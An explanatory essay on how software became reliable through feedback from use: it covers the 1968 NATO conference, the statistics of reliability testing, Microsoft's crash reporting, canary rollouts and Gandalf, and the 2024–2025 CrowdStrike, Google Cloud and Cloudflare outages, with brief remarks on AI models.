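# How software became reliable through use: staged rollouts, bug reports, postmortems and patches, and what carries over to AI models

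## How did software come to rely on feedback from use?

Much of the software that people depend on became reliable after its release. Its makers learned where it failed, traced the causes and sent out corrections, in some cases for decades. Engineers in every field learn from failures, but a car maker that finds a bad part has to recall the cars, while a software company can often correct most copies within days at almost no cost per copy. That difference has shaped how companies write, test and sell programs. Developers of AI models now release and update their products in much the same way, but it is unclear how much of the older practice will work for them.

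A defect, which programmers usually call a bug, is a flaw in a program. A failure is an occasion when a system does not do what it should. A latent defect, one that nobody has noticed yet, can sit in released software for years before some circumstance triggers a failure. The feedback loop that removes such defects has five steps: expose the software to use, detect failures, diagnose them, repair the software and distribute the repair.

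In an invented example, a small firm sells a program that gyms use to sign up members. When someone joins, the program sets the renewal date by adding one to the year and keeping the day and month. The firm releases the program in 2021, and gyms use it without trouble for almost three years. On 29 February 2024, receptionists at several dozen gyms enter a new member, and the program calculates a renewal date of 29 February 2025, which does not exist, and closes. The firm detects the failures through phone calls from a few receptionists and through telemetry (data that running software automatically sends back to its makers), which lists forty sudden closings before noon, all on the same screen. To diagnose the failures, a programmer sets a test computer's clock to 29 February, signs up a member and watches the program close. The firm then writes a one-line patch (a change that repairs a defect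 in released software) to move the renewal to 28 February. It distributes the patch over the internet, and most gyms have it by morning. A gym that keeps its computer offline still has the defect, and its program will fail again on 29 February 2028 if it signs up a member that day.

The loop can break at any step. If the firm had had no telemetry, and the receptionists had just tried again on 1 March, when the program worked, instead of reporting the failure, it might never have learned of the problem.

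### From mailed tapes to daily releases

In the 1960s the same loop ran on paper forms, magnetic tape and punched cards. In October 1968, more than fifty people from eleven countries discussed the state of programming at a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee in Garmisch, Germany. The conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), is a good record of this loop and consists largely of quotations, many of them complaints. Ascher Opler of IBM said that the latest release of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers, was due to correct 1,074 errors, or more than eleven a day with a release every 90 days. His colleague R. C. Hastings answered that many of the errors were trivial, perhaps just slips in the documentation. One participant wanted manufacturers to stop using their customers as testers, but another thought customers had to expect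 it, since no large manufacturer could try its software in every setting where it would run.

Some ways of collecting feedback from users already existed. Control Data, a rival of IBM, gave its customers a form for reporting bugs, and one of its planning documents set the goal of correcting 85% of reports within 30 days and all of them within 60. When the company let customers choose between waiting for a finished update and taking monthly updates that it had not fully tested, every customer chose the monthly updates. Finding out about bugs still depended on someone filling in the form or, as Hastings remarked, knowing the right person. The computer scientist Alan Perlis proposed a slower form of telemetry, in which delivered systems would collect performance data to be sent back to the manufacturer, but he knew of nowhere that did this routinely.

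C. P. Enlart, of IBM's program library in France, warned that during distribution one faulty card reader could put an unnoticed error into hundreds of copies, and that someone might discover it months later in a remote location. Brian Randell, one of the report's two editors, said manufacturers would have a great incentive to improve their first releases if copying software cost as much as copying hardware. The incentive was weak because copying software cost almost nothing.

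Later writers took the Garmisch complaints as the discovery of a "software crisis", but several historians think the label claims too much. In *Dijkstra's Crisis* (2010), Haigh found the phrase only once in the 1968 report, in an aside by the editors. He traces its spread to a 1972 lecture by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had attended Garmisch. Haigh also counted 60 participants, of whom 24 came from universities, ten from corporate research laboratories and none from the banks, insurers and manufacturers that employed most of the world's programmers. He adds in *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010) that "software" then meant mainly operating systems and programming languages, so the alarm did not extend to a company's payroll program. Ensmenger and Aspray interpret the crisis more broadly, as one of programming labour.

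Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches Before the Notion*, calls the usual description of the software crisis "greatly exaggerated" and disputes that engineering methods reached software only after Garmisch. His main case is SAGE, the American air-defence system of the 1950s, for which more than 800 programmers wrote 1.1 million instructions under a nine-phase plan. SAGE is good evidence that the methods were older, but weaker evidence that programming was in good health, since by Hellige's own account the software was a year late and about half the programmers spent their time adjusting programs to changes in other programs. Practitioners have mostly kept the usual description. The historian Abbate (2012) noticed a computer scientist calling the crisis "well-documented" just as her fellow historians were abandoning the idea.

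The quarrel matters less to the history of feedback than it might seem. Hastings, the only IBM participant whom Haigh places in a mainstream product group, objected to the gloom and said his users seemed reasonably satisfied, but he too wanted to get corrections to them faster.

That took about thirty years. Manufacturers kept mailing fixes, first on tape and later on disk. Opler had already noted in 1968 that it was better to batch corrections, but that customers could not wait a year for them. The service pack of the 1990s was one compromise, a large bundle of patches that the maker tested together and the customer installed at once. Microsoft issued half a dozen for Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996. From 1998, its customers could download patches over the internet through Windows Update. Programs that report their own crashes, close to what Perlis had wanted, became common on desktop computers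 a few years later.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change, let strangers find and diagnose failures. The Mozilla project put its bug tracker, Bugzilla, on the public web in 1998. Users could report a failure there, check whether someone else had run into it, and attach a proposed fix.

The web changed software distribution most. When a program runs on a company's own servers, the company updates its copy and users get the new version the next time they load the page. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr was releasing changes ten or more times a day. Companies that ran programs this way also had to keep them running at all hours. Google's approach to this work began in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss took charge of a team of seven engineers and expanded it with people who could write software, where other companies used system administrators. Google called the work site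 reliability engineering. It limited manual operations to half of the engineers' time so that they would spend the rest writing programs to do that work. It later gave each service an error budget, an agreed amount of allowable failure.

### Why testing before release was not enough

Companies could in principle have avoided all this by finding the defects before release, but Opler told the Garmisch conference that proper testing of large programming systems was "virtually impossible", because customers ran them on so many combinations of equipment and components. Even if a laboratory could reproduce every customer's computer, there would still be an arithmetical obstacle.

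Suppose that each use of a program fails with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean uses wants to know which values of p the record rules out. At 95% confidence, the tester rejects every value of p under which so clean a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The borderline value satisfies

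(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n. A tester therefore needs about three million uses without a failure to claim fewer than one failure per million. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million uses.

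A laboratory that runs one test a second needs 35 days to run three million tests. A product with a million users who each use it three times a day gets that many trials in a day. This is a large part of the case for learning from use, though the calculation overstates how much either method reveals. It assumes that someone would notice every failure and that the trials resemble the use for which reliability is claimed. It also applies only to one fixed version of the program. A patched program is strictly a new one, and the patch may have introduced a new defect.

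Software that controls aircraft must be so reliable that measuring its failure rate by testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in 1993 how long it would take for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so a test of one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but a single failure is too few for a sound estimate.

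Butler and Finelli tried to shorten the wait by extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first correction to under 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

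Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer can reasonably believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Other evidence offers limited help. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance of success in the eleventh is 11/12, which is encouraging for most purposes but far short of what an airliner needs.

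Littlewood and Strigini also showed why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. In tests of a military command system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total time on test grew nearly twelvefold. Testing reveals the defects that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the defects each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a defect is unlikely to appear on a single machine, but across two million machines running around the clock, it would cause an error about once a day.

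### What safety-critical fields do instead

Some software is very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from many copies already in use. Where the first failure may kill people, engineers need grounds for confidence before use, so they have looked for other kinds of evidence.

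Civil aviation relies on prescribed practice. DO-178, the guidance for certifying airliner software, sets out how developers should work and what they should document. It sets no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method can estimate them with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted a method that fell short of proof. IEC 61508, a safety standard used across many industries, does recommend statistical testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

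British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s instead barred a plant's designers from assuming that its safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed better protection than that, it had to come from separate, redundant safety systems.

Redundancy within the software works less well. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption of independent failures with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others and different programmers get the same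 ones wrong.

Mathematical proof is another way to show that software is reliable. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical systems need it, and that it is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Even then, the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judged the results were correct. Hardly anyone had collected evidence on how well the prescribed practices worked. Some practitioners they respected rejected failure probabilities for software altogether, because they thought using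 them invited self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini kept using probabilities because they saw no other way to argue about which practices give better assurance. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should make of expensive safety analyses that so often turn out wrong. Under the 1993 argument, a regulator had few choices: allow the system into service with limited confidence, keep it out, or openly accept a weaker requirement for its first years of operation, which is a political decision about risk.

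## What do crash reports from millions of machines show?

Makers of desktop software did not have to prove it was reliable before selling it, so they could let customers run it and count the failures. By the late 1990s Microsoft had tens of millions of copies of Windows and Office in use, and its programmers could no longer read every report or tell which problems affected the most people. In 1999 the company combined two tools, one that diagnosed system crashes and one that collected data about program crashes, into a service called Windows Error Reporting. The service automates much of the work of detecting and diagnosing errors, and it helps to distribute repairs. Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues (2009) described in *Debugging in the (Very) Large* how it worked on about a billion computers. They all worked for Microsoft, and most of what is publicly known about the service's results comes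 from them.

### From a crash to a bucket

A report begins when a program crashes, fails to install or does not respond to the user for five seconds. The user's computer labels the failure with the program's name and version, the module (the component file) that was running, and the offset (the position of the failed instruction in that module). In the earlier gym program example, every copy that closed on 29 February would have produced the same label, because every copy failed at the same instruction.

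If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft, where a server adds one to the count for that label. Microsoft uses the word "bucket" for a group of reports that probably share a cause. More than 90% of reports stop here, because the company already has enough data about the bucket. For the rest, the server requests a minidump, a small extract of the computer's memory that records what the program was doing and which modules it had loaded. By default, the service tries to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. A programmer who needs more can request full memory dumps, log files or settings from the next computers that fail in the same way. One team collected 100,000 dumps to trace a set of freezes.

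The label often points to the wrong code. A program may crash inside a routine that copies memory only because another routine gave it a bad address. Software on the server therefore examines the dump, which lists the chain of function calls that led to the crash, and gives each function a priority from 0 to 5. Copying routines get 0 because they are never the cause, the core of Windows gets 1, and most other code gets 4. The software attributes the crash to the function with the highest priority and, if necessary, moves the report to a different bucket. By 2009 it had about 500 rules for sorting reports, and Microsoft was adding about one a week.

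The sorting is far from perfect. During internal trials of Office 2010, as many as 37% of PowerPoint's reports may have landed in the wrong bucket because the rules split reports of the same defect among several buckets. The opposite mistake, putting two defects in one bucket, does less harm than it might because after programmers fix the first defect, continuing reports reveal the second.

When a fix exists, programmers attach a web link to the bucket. The next user who reports that crash gets a page with the patch, a newer version or instructions for avoiding the problem. In 2009, 47% of crash reports from the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, led to such a page. Many of those users had been running out-of-date software without knowing it.

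### What Microsoft learned from the counts

Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft used tools that analyse code without running it, and programmers fixed more than 100,000 defects that the tools found. Microsoft then gave test versions to outside users, whose crash reports led programmers to another 5,000 defects. Crash reporting was no substitute for the analysis tools, which found at least 20 times as many defects, but every earlier check had missed those 5,000.

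In data from Windows and six other Microsoft products, a defect that the service reported was 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as one that a person reported. Glerum and colleagues attribute this to what the reports contain, since a machine records the program's internal state while a person describes symptoms. Selection may also account for some of the difference, because the service alerts programmers only after enough reports of an unsolved crash have come in, whereas a person can report a problem that nobody else has.

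Collecting many reports also let Microsoft diagnose bugs that it could not have diagnosed from a single report. It once received many reports of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events, and judging from the dumps, the fault seemed to be in Windows itself. But 96% of the failing computers had a certain driver (a program that operates a hardware device) from another company, a much higher share than among computers in general. Microsoft approached the company, which found that its driver was corrupting memory. The driver might not have been running when a computer crashed, so a programmer with only one dump could easily have missed it.

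In 2007 the service began to receive crash reports from computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer had already found and documented the fault but did not know it occurred so often. It released a fix on the tenth day, and within two more days reports had fallen to 20% of their peak. The counts therefore measured how far the fix had spread as well as how common the failure was.

Still, the number of reports can be much higher than the number of people affected. In February 2007, a malicious program called Renos made Vista's desktop crash and restart in a loop, and reports rose to almost 1.2 million a day. They came from relatively few computers, one of which sent 27,000 reports.

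The service's overall effect on software quality is harder to judge. One driver maker addressed its 20 most reported problems within 30 days of joining, and its share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8% in five months. Across Windows XP, crashes from most kinds of driver fell each year from 2004 to 2006 relative to hardware failures. This comparison assumed that hardware failures stayed about as common over those years, which Microsoft could not confirm. Anti-virus drivers did not follow the trend, probably because their makers kept rewriting them.

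### A few defects cause most failures

Programmers could make progress quickly because a few defects caused many of the reports. In the Office 2010 trials, with 9,000 users inside Microsoft, the top 20 defects accounted for 30% to 50% of all reports, according to a later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. After three weeks, programmers had fixed defects responsible for more than 22% of the reports. The smallest buckets, about 90% of the total, together held a quarter of the reports.

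Ed Adams of IBM had found a similar pattern by 1984. Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and estimated how often each defect would trouble a single user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprinted the figures. The nine products included an operating system, a programming language and a database, yet their distributions were almost the same. These are the averages:

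| Average time between failures, for one user | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each class's share of the defects divided by its time between failures, scaled so that the results add up to 100%. A user of a product with 1,000 defects in these proportions would experience a failure about every 43 days. Removing the 616 defects that cause failures least often would lengthen that interval by little more than a day, while removing only the 14 that cause them most often would lengthen it to 93 days. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) concluded from the same IBM data that errors per thousand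 lines of code, the usual measure of quality, was "irrelevant and misleading" as a guide to reliability.

Cobb and Mills concluded from the table that testers who imitate ordinary use tend to find the frequent defects first, while testers who try to exercise every path through a program are as likely to find a rare defect as a frequent one. They estimated that imitating ordinary use was 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures. Both were promoting a development method built around such testing, but the advantage follows from the arithmetic if the testers really do imitate ordinary use.

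Even testers who imitate ordinary use will probably miss a defect from the first row of the table. Suppose that a company tests the program on 1,000 machines, day and night, for a year. That is 1,000 years of running, so the expected number of failures is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

Suppose a defect makes a machine fail once every 5,000 years on average. A company would have to run about 15,000 machines for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. On a billion machines, the same defect causes 200,000 failures a year, or about 550 a day. An individual user sees too few failures to find a pattern. When Microsoft gave an early version of its MSN Explorer program to 3.6 million people, fewer than 0.18% of them had two or more failures in 30 days. But pooled reports from many users helped Microsoft find defects in Windows NT and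 Office that were more than five years old and had caused failures too rarely for anyone to isolate them in a laboratory.

### When a repair is worth making

Adams asked whether customers should install fixes before they have any trouble or wait until a failure occurs. Most of the benefit of installing fixes early came from fixing the few defects that caused failures most often, and users found those defects soon after release. For older code, Adams thought the typical customer would do better to wait, partly because a fix can contain a mistake of its own.

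A calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Fixing a defect that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures per user per year. Suppose that one such fix in 100 introduces a new defect that causes a failure every five years. On average, each fix then adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 failures per user per year, ten times as many as it removes. A fix with the same risk would be well worth making for a defect that causes a failure every 1.58 years. Having more users does not change these ratios, because a faulty fix reaches all of them, but it does help the maker notice the mistake quickly. Microsoft's teams watched the crash counts after each update to see whether the old crash had become rarer and whether new ones had appeared.

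The rate at which fixes do harm is less certain. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. In his own summary, Adams warns only that fixes can cause additional problems. The stronger claim suited Cobb and Mills's argument that programmers should replace debugging with logical proof.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how far use and repair can be expected to improve a program. Suppose a defect causes failures at an average rate λ, and the maker removes it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives a period of use t is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

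λe^(−λt).

This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. Defects that cause more frequent failures are probably gone already, and rarer ones contribute little. A program that began with N defects therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). If it began with 100 defects and has been in use for 1,000 machine-years, the average time to the next failure on one machine should be at least 27 years.

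The result assumes that the pattern of use stays the same and that repairs are immediate and correct. If the maker needs to see d failures before it can diagnose a defect, the bound on the failure rate becomes d times as high, so there is good reason to collect useful data with the first few reports. A bad repair matters less in the long run, because the new defect can also be found through use. In one of the experiments that Bishop and Bloomfield checked against the theory, a faulty correction caused a failure far earlier than the bound suggested but had little effect on later progress. In field data from telephone switches, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum.

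### Do defects found in testing predict failures in use?

Software makers would need crash reports less if testing showed where users would have trouble. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson examined this in a 2000 study of two releases of a telephone switching system, sampling 140 modules with 1,669 recorded defects from one release and 246 modules with 3,646 from the other. A few modules contained most of the defects but not most of the code. However, modules with many defects before release did not reliably have many after it.

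Two later studies found evidence against the last point. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the work on three other telecommunications projects and found that the same modules tended to cause trouble before and after release. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) found further support for the link in five releases of another switching product. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome for *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* as mixed.

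Uneven testing could explain the conflict. A module with many recorded defects may be badly written, or testers may have spent more time on it and left fewer defects for users to find. Neither the original study nor the first replication had data on testing effort. Andersson and Runeson suggested instead that some modules are central to a system's design and remain prone to defects throughout its life. The second replication is also limited as a test of what users experience, because it counted defects found in site tests, before the product went into operation, as "post-release". The present evidence supports closely watching modules that had many defects in testing, but gives little reason to stop watching those that had few.

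### Failures that never reach the maker

Windows can detect a crash because the program stops, but a spreadsheet that adds up a column incorrectly keeps running, and nothing is sent to Microsoft. Some serious security defects stayed hidden for years partly because they caused no crashes. An AI model that gives a wrong answer does not crash either, so its maker depends heavily on users to notice the error.

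Programmers can detect some silent failures if they know what a correct result looks like. Microsoft let them add checks that send a report when a condition that should always hold is false, even if the program keeps running. Vista also checked some pages of memory that should have contained only zeros, and reported any that did not. Those reports exposed faults in hardware and in the built-in software of one brand of laptop. There is no comparably simple check for whether a letter has the right tone or a forecast is sensible.

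Failures also go unreported because the service sends nothing unless the user or an administrator has agreed, and the default answer is no. Microsoft estimated that users submitted 40% to 50% of their error reports on Windows XP, and 70% to 80% on Vista, after the company let people agree once to all future reports. If users submit half of the reports, a defect has to cause two failures on average before the maker receives a report, which doubles Bishop and Bloomfield's bound.

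Privacy also limits what each report contains. Microsoft's software blanks out serial numbers. It also collects as little as possible of the memory where programs keep their working data, because it cannot reliably find and remove personal information there. That memory may hold the document that caused the crash. Companies can send their employees' reports to a private server and pass on only some of them, or none.

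People who take part in a trial may differ from other users. During the trial of a large Windows XP update, nearly 5% of crash reports came from computers whose owners had set the processor to run faster than its rated speed, which can cause crashes. After the general release, the share fell to around 1%.

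## How does a staged rollout limit the damage of a bad change?

Since a patch can itself be faulty, a company can limit the harm with a staged rollout, releasing a change to a growing share of users or machines and checking for trouble between stages. This slows distribution, the last step of the feedback loop, so that each group's use can expose faults, and the company can detect them, before the next group gets the change. New programs and new settings trigger most of Google's incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers.

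### From the company's own staff to everyone

The first users are often employees, who can describe a failure to the programmers directly. The change then goes to a canary, a small group that engineers watch for signs of failure. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

The company then waits, because some failures take time to appear. A program with a memory leak, for example, gradually uses more of the computer's memory and may run for hours before it crashes. A canary that runs only at night may miss a fault that appears only under heavy traffic. If nothing goes wrong, the company widens the release. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists the stages for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service: a test environment, a canary, a pilot group, a lightly used region, a busier region, half of the paired regions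 and then the other half.

At each stage, software can compare the updated machines with a control group that still runs the old version. Comparing them with their own results from the day before is riskier, because traffic may have changed too. The software also has to measure the two versions separately. In one of Google's examples, a new version fails on 20% of requests, and the canary (the group of updated machines) handles 5% of traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which is hard to see on a graph of all traffic.

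If the canary does clearly worse than the control group, the company halts the rollout and returns the affected machines to the previous version. This rollback is usually faster than a repair because nobody has to understand the failure first. Google has automated much of the decision. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service that compares the two groups' measurements, after which the release may go ahead, roll back or wait for a person.

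Engineers still have to choose the measurements. Google prefers those that reflect what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poorer choice, since it can rise without affecting users. If the canary and control groups share a database, a bad change can slow both groups and hide the difference between them.

Few companies publish estimates of how many failures staged rollouts prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that they prevent a quarter of all incidents at Waze, the navigation app. Davidovich worked on Waze's systems, so this is the company's own estimate.

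### What a canary can detect

Suppose that a service handles 10 million requests a day, spread evenly, and that the canary receives 1% of them, or 100,000. The old version fails on 0.10% of requests, so the canary should produce 100 errors a day. A new version that fails on 0.15% will produce about 150. If errors occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, here √100 = 10. The excess is therefore

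(150 − 100)/10 = 5 standard deviations.

Chance alone would produce 150 or more errors on about two days in a million. The expected number is estimated from the control group, and the estimate is good because that group's count of about 9,900 errors a day varies by only about 1%.

More generally, let p be the old error rate and δ the increase. After n requests the canary has about nδ extra errors, against a standard deviation of √(np), so the excess in standard deviations is

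z = δ√(n/p).

Halving the increase therefore quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. In this service, a rise from 0.10% to 0.20% reaches five standard deviations in six hours, but a rise to 0.11% takes 25 days. A 5% canary would shorten the 25 days to five but expose five times as many users to the new version at any one time.

A company in a hurry can act on weaker evidence, at the price of more false alarms. If it halts a rollout whenever a measurement is two standard deviations too high, a harmless change will trip any one measurement about 2.3% of the time. With 12 independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is

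1 − 0.977¹² ≈ 24%.

Google recommends using perhaps a dozen measurements at most, and warns that operators may ignore or disable a canary process that gives noisy results.

A canary is less likely to catch rare failures. A failure that affects one request in ten million will happen about once a day across the whole service, but has only a 1% chance of appearing in the canary that day. If the canary handles 100,000 requests without a certain kind of failure, engineers can conclude only that its rate is below 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). At that rate, the full service would have 300 such failures a day.

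If a defect affects only one model of server and the canary has no servers of that model, the canary won't reveal the defect however long it runs. Errors also aren't always independent. For example, one customer's program that retries a failed request 50 times can produce half a day's expected errors.

### Feature flags and changes that cannot be undone

A feature flag is a switch in a program that lets developers turn a piece of code on or off without releasing a new version. The gym software firm in the earlier example could send every gym an update with a new payment screen switched off, then turn the screen on for five gyms, then for 50. If the screen fails, the firm can turn it off within seconds and leave the rest of the update in place.

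A rollback restores the old program but not necessarily the old data. Suppose the update also converts the membership records to a format that the old program cannot read, and the gyms sign up 200 people before the firm finds a fault. The firm could restore the previous night's backup along with the old program, but it would lose the records of the 200 new members. To make a rollback possible without that loss, the new version could store records in both formats for a few weeks, until the firm no longer expects to need the old one.

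Deletions are worse, because going back to the old program doesn't restore the data the new one erased. The firm also can't recall an email or easily reverse a card payment. For changes like these, it needs to back up its data and test the change on a copy, and it has good reason to start with a very small group.

### Microsoft's Gandalf

In a large service, engineers may notice a problem without knowing which change to halt. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day in 2018, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in one day. Microsoft built Gandalf to identify the responsible rollout and stop it.

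Gandalf sorts error messages into types and uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. When a count differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations, Gandalf looks for a change that could explain it. On each machine with the error, a change installed before the error gains points and a change installed afterwards loses points, which helps rule out changes that arrived while the error was already occurring. Gandalf weights the points 8, 4, 2 and 1 over successively longer periods, so a change made an hour earlier counts for more than one made three days earlier.

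Gandalf then rules out any suspect change that can't account for at least 80% of the machines with the error. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines, clusters and customers are affected to justify stopping the rollout. A fast version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each installation and takes about five minutes, while a slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

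During eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' programs, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. No bad rollout of this kind caused a high-impact outage. Of the rollouts that Gandalf stopped, 99.2% had not yet reached production, the machines that serve ordinary customers.

Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 deployments for the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 real problems, or 94.9%. Li and colleagues report that rate as 99.8%, but their figure seems to be the share of approved deployments that turned out to be sound, roughly 1,159 of 1,161.

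These are good results, but nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked for Microsoft. Azure already had staged rollouts and simpler alarms, and the figures do not show how many of the 155 failures those would have caught. Gandalf also cut the time for a full deployment by more than half, partly because teams no longer had to clear each suspicious alert by email.

Two cases show what Gandalf added. In one, a team was sure that some errors in the canary had nothing to do with its update and had the release manager override the alarm. Gandalf stopped the update again at the pilot stage, and the team then found that its change had caused the errors. In the other, machines began to crash 24 hours after a network update because the installation script had missed one hardware revision.

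In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer's later update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the later update. Even if Gandalf had identified the faulty update, rolling it back would not by itself have restored the folder.

### Three outages that staging did not stop

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's program runs inside the Windows kernel and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New code went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection patterns, which CrowdStrike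 treated as data, skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

The defect was in code that CrowdStrike had released in February. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the tests and the earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in that field, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The software that checked patterns before release had approved this one because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

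CrowdStrike withdrew the pattern after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but a computer that crashes while starting up may not run long enough to download a correction. By 29 July, about 99% of sensors were online again. CrowdStrike added checks on the number of values and began releasing patterns to a canary group first and then to wider groups, waiting after each. It also gave customers more control over when and where to install them.

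Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 also began with code that had already passed through a staged rollout. On 29 May, Google added a new check to Service Control, the program that verifies that each request is within a customer's permissions and limits, and released it region by region. The new code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed during the rollout. On 12 June an automated update introduced one with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reprints Google's full report, describes how Service Control could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region.

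Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail and nine other office products. Its engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered within two hours, but in one of the largest, the restarting programs overloaded a database, which delayed recovery. Google promised to copy such data gradually, to let requests through if a check fails, and to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag.

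Google thinks a flag would have let it catch the defect in staging. That seems right only if the trial had also included a policy with blank fields, because those fields trigger the failure. Gradually copying the policy data addresses the problem more directly.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. The company uses a file of about 60 traits to recognise automated visitors, and it sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with attackers. That day its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicates. The file grew past the 200-entry limit in the program that handles traffic, and the program crashed.

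The permissions change was itself gradual, but this only made the failure harder to diagnose. Only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file, so the network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. Engineers at first suspected an attack (Cloudflare, 2025). Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

On 5 December another configuration change, part of an effort to protect customers from a new vulnerability, cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that new software had to pass several gates but configuration did not. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and reverses a bad change automatically. Programs that cannot read a new configuration file now keep using the old one where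 possible. Snapstone also covers control flags, because one was involved in the December outage. Feature flags make staged rollouts easier, but turning one on everywhere at once skips the stages.

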